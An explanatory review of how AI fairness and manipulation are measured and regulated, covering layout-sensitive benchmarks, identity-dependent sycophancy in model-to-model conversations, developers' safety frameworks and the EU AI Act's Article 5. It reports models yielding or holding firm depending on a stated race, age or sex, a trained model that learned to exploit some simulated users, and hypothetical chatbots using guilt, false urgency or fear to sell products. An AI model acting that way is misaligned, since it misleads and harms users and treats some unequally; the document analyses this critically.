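Standard fairness scores can depend heavily on how the question is laid out. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two benchmarks. BBQ asks questions that invite stereotyped answers, and Difference-Awareness tests whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. The researchers presented the answer choices in 11 ways, for example with letters, with numbers or not at all, and asked for either the answer or the reasoning first. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

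They then calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that the layout accounts for. The median η² was 0.55 and 0.61 for the two BBQ scores, and 0.90 and 0.85 for the two Difference-Awareness scores. Changing only the layout could move a model from one end of a ranking to the other.

A large share of the variation can still be a small amount of bias. For example, Tang and colleagues report that one model's most extreme score for bias about physical appearance was 57 times as large as its least extreme score, and in the opposite direction, but the two scores were only 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratio is high mainly because the second score is almost zero. The change in ranking is more worrying for anyone using such a benchmark to choose the fairest model.

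The researchers propose observing how models behave in conversation instead. For each of eight open-weight models, they had two copies discuss benchmark questions. One copy received an identity, such as a Black physician, and the other received none. The main measure was the shift rate, which is how often, after the two disagreed, one adopted the other's previous answer in the next round. If a copy switches after 50 of 200 disagreements when told it is White and after 40 of 200 when told it is Black, the shift rate is 25% for the White identity and 20% for the Black identity.

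Across 8 million conversations, some patterns appeared on all three benchmarks. Models from the Ministral and Qwen families in particular held their positions more firmly when told they were Black, older or female than when told they were White, young or male. GLM 4.7 Flash conceded more often when the other participant was identified as Black rather than White. If the same happened with real users, sycophancy would become a fairness problem, because some people's mistakes would go uncorrected more often than others'.

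This is good evidence that a single fairness score is unreliable, but it doesn't show that standard scores are unrelated to behaviour. Tang and colleagues report no direct comparison between each model's benchmark score and its behaviour in conversation. They also used one layout for all the conversations, so they didn't test whether their own measure changes with layout, as the benchmark scores did. They argue that any effect of the layout cancels out when they subtract one shift rate from another, which is reasonable unless the layout also changes how a model reacts to identity. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether anyone received worse help.

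### What an average hides

TrustGen gives each model an overall score out of 100. An average is convenient, but it can hide a weakness in one area behind a strength in another. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) provides an example by comparing the language model Gemma 1.1 7B with versions that have some of its internal connections removed.

| Version | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
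|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.19% | 60.13% | 68.90% | 44.73% | 63.99% |
| One of the reduced versions | 74.87% | 52.70% | 63.57% | 54.50% | 61.41% |

The original model has the higher overall score, but the reduced version is almost ten points better on fairness, so someone who chose by the overall score would pick the less fair model.

Averaging scores is especially misleading for personalisation, manipulation and fairness because one design choice can affect all three. Suppose an assistant that ignores a user's profile scores 40 for useful tailoring, 90 for resisting sycophancy and 95 for equal treatment, while a version that uses the profile freely scores 95, 60 and 70 on the same measures. Both average 75, but they would give the user very different advice, and no formula can decide which version the user should want.

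Some newer evaluations therefore report results separately for each category. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental health, gives sycophancy its own category alongside fairness, privacy and five others. No model tested did well in every category, and the general-purpose models had marked problems with sycophancy.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a profile of eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators convert each result to a band from 0 to 4 and publish the profile instead of a single total. If a specific decision needs a total, they must announce and justify the weights before scoring. A few serious failures override the usual scoring. For example, if at least 20% of an agent's actions break a safety rule, its safety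 band is zero, regardless of its other results.

Their framework covers the whole system that a developer would release, including its prompts, tools and interface, so it could cover memory, which earlier benchmarks mostly left out. But its list of metrics includes none for manipulation, and it mentions sycophancy only as an example of an extra test that an educational chatbot might need. Fairness is measured as the difference in results between groups. Transparency largely means good documentation and calibrated confidence, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A well-calibrated assistant could still give Dana advice shaped by her fear of redundancy without telling her so.

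Raza and colleagues adopt an international standard's definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Benk and Sokol's objection applies to this definition, since an assistant can meet Dana's expectations more easily by changing them. The framework also still needs testing on real systems.

### Developers' own rules

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a potentially dangerous capability. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company has to review whether its safeguards are adequate. In November 2025, Google reported that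 Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues later found that the same model could change people's choices about imaginary investments, which is much less serious than the severe harm described in the threshold.

The threshold applies to large-scale misuse, so a companion app that makes lonely users feel guilty about saying goodbye could do a lot of harm while staying far below it.

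Under the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023), OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, and in August 2024 it rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium. OpenAI dropped the category from the second version (April 2025), so a high persuasion score no longer triggers a restriction under the framework. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

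One argument for removing the threshold is that persuasion experiments show no obvious point at which persuasion becomes dangerous, and many uses of persuasion are harmless or good. But removing it also removes a commitment that outsiders could check. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec told models not to flatter users or steer them towards the model's own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. These instructions are sensible, but a developer can publish them without stating how often its models may break them.

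In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Honesty and human agency are relevant to manipulation. A broad value can cover situations that no one foresaw, but it is harder to test than a specific rule, such as one against inventing a deadline.

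Anthropic's norms are the most specific about legitimate influence. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) allows the company's models to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. The models may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and they must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency or threats.

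The constitution also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This check would detect a hidden sales target, but it works less well for open guilt-tripping, which the rule against exploiting emotions has to cover. These norms apply to Claude's own attempts to influence the person it is talking to. Whether it should help a user write a persuasive speech depends instead on the harm the speech could do.

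Developers use both documents to guide training, but the training may fail, so neither document is evidence of how the models behave. To find out, an evaluator would have to turn each norm into a test, such as giving the model a commission to earn and measuring how often it conceals a cheaper product.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. Its first two prohibitions concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

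The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people don't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
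4. The decision causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A distorting effect on behaviour is enough, so nobody has to prove that the company wanted it. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (February 2025), a system can count as "purposefully" manipulative if it learned the techniques in training, even if no one intended it to. That would matter for a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users.

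The second prohibition covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. A company that breaks either prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

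Suppose Dana lived in Dublin instead of Hull, and an insurer's chatbot used her fear of redundancy to sell her a useless policy for €15 a month. Her case would be hard to bring under the second prohibition. The Act gives extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable economic situation, and a low-paid worker with a steady job may not qualify. Anxiety isn't a listed vulnerability unless it is severe enough to count as a disability.

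The first prohibition fits better, because the chatbot exploited her fear to impair her judgement. But she loses €180 a year, which may not be significant harm. If 100,000 customers bought the same policy, together they would lose €18 million a year. The Act mentions harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time, but it doesn't say how many small losses add up to a significant one. Its introductory text also states that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself if it complies with the law.

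Article 5 largely doesn't cover unequal service. Its ban may apply if a chatbot exploits older people's confusion to sell them a ruinous investment. But a chatbot that only gives older people less accurate answers than it gives younger people hasn't distorted their behaviour in the sense that Article 5 requires, although anti-discrimination laws might apply.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

A different part of the Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models. As Raza and colleagues explain, a model can qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means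 that they comply.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess under the code's safety chapter. The others are cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter describes manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It particularly highlights long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

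Signatories have to estimate the risk, decide in advance what level they would accept, and reduce it if necessary. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Companies that breach the underlying duties in the Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code explicitly includes personalised targeting in this risk, which makes it more relevant to assistants with memory than the older benchmarks are. But its scope is limited to large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a model that occasionally harms a few isolated users could pass. Raza and colleagues link their framework to the code and to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but their comparison doesn't include Article 5.

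### Counting tactics and proving harm

Whether a system violates Article 5 depends on how it affected people, or probably would, but many tests of manipulation count the manipulative tactics in a model's replies. For example, one chatbot might use guilt or false urgency in 30% of its replies, but its users ignore these tactics. Another might use them in only 2% of its replies but talk 50 people into loans they can't repay. A count of tactics would rank the first chatbot as worse, even though the second is much more likely to break the law.

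Such mismatches could be common. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments and in PUPPET, measures of manipulative tactics poorly predicted how much people's beliefs changed.

Counting tactics still provides useful evidence for the first condition of the ban, and a developer can do it before anyone is harmed. An experiment with a control group can provide evidence for the second and third. Suppose 60 of 100 people buy a policy after talking to the chatbot, compared with 35 of 100 who read a neutral leaflet. The chatbot probably caused about 25 extra sales. But the experiment can't show which of the 60 buyers would otherwise have decided differently, so it is better evidence against the company than for any particular customer's claim.

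It also can't show that the chatbot's manipulation caused those sales unless a third group talks to a chatbot that argues honestly for the same policy.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to test, because researchers cannot ethically inflict it on participants. Regulators would have to combine laboratory results with complaints, sales records and conversation logs, most of which only the company has. They can act before harm occurs if it is "reasonably likely", but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

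| Instrument | What it measures or restricts | Whom it looks at | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust, TrustLLM and TrustGen | Answers to test prompts | Models, with no real users | Published scores |
| Tang and colleagues' conversations | Whether identity changes how readily a model switches position | Pairs of AI agents | Research findings only |
| Raza and colleagues' framework | Eight dimensions, without a metric for manipulation | Complete AI systems | A profile, with limits on the score after some serious failures |
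| Google DeepMind's threshold | Whether misuse of a model could change beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm | People in experiments, as a guide to large-scale misuse | A review of safeguards before release |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | How models should treat users | OpenAI's models | Guides training, with no release threshold for persuasion |
| Anthropic's constitution | Which means of influence are legitimate | Claude models | Guides training and limits what operators can instruct |
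| Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm or is likely to | People affected in the EU | A ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Code of Practice | The systemic risk of harmful manipulation | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Signatories must assess and reduce the risk; breaches of the Act's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
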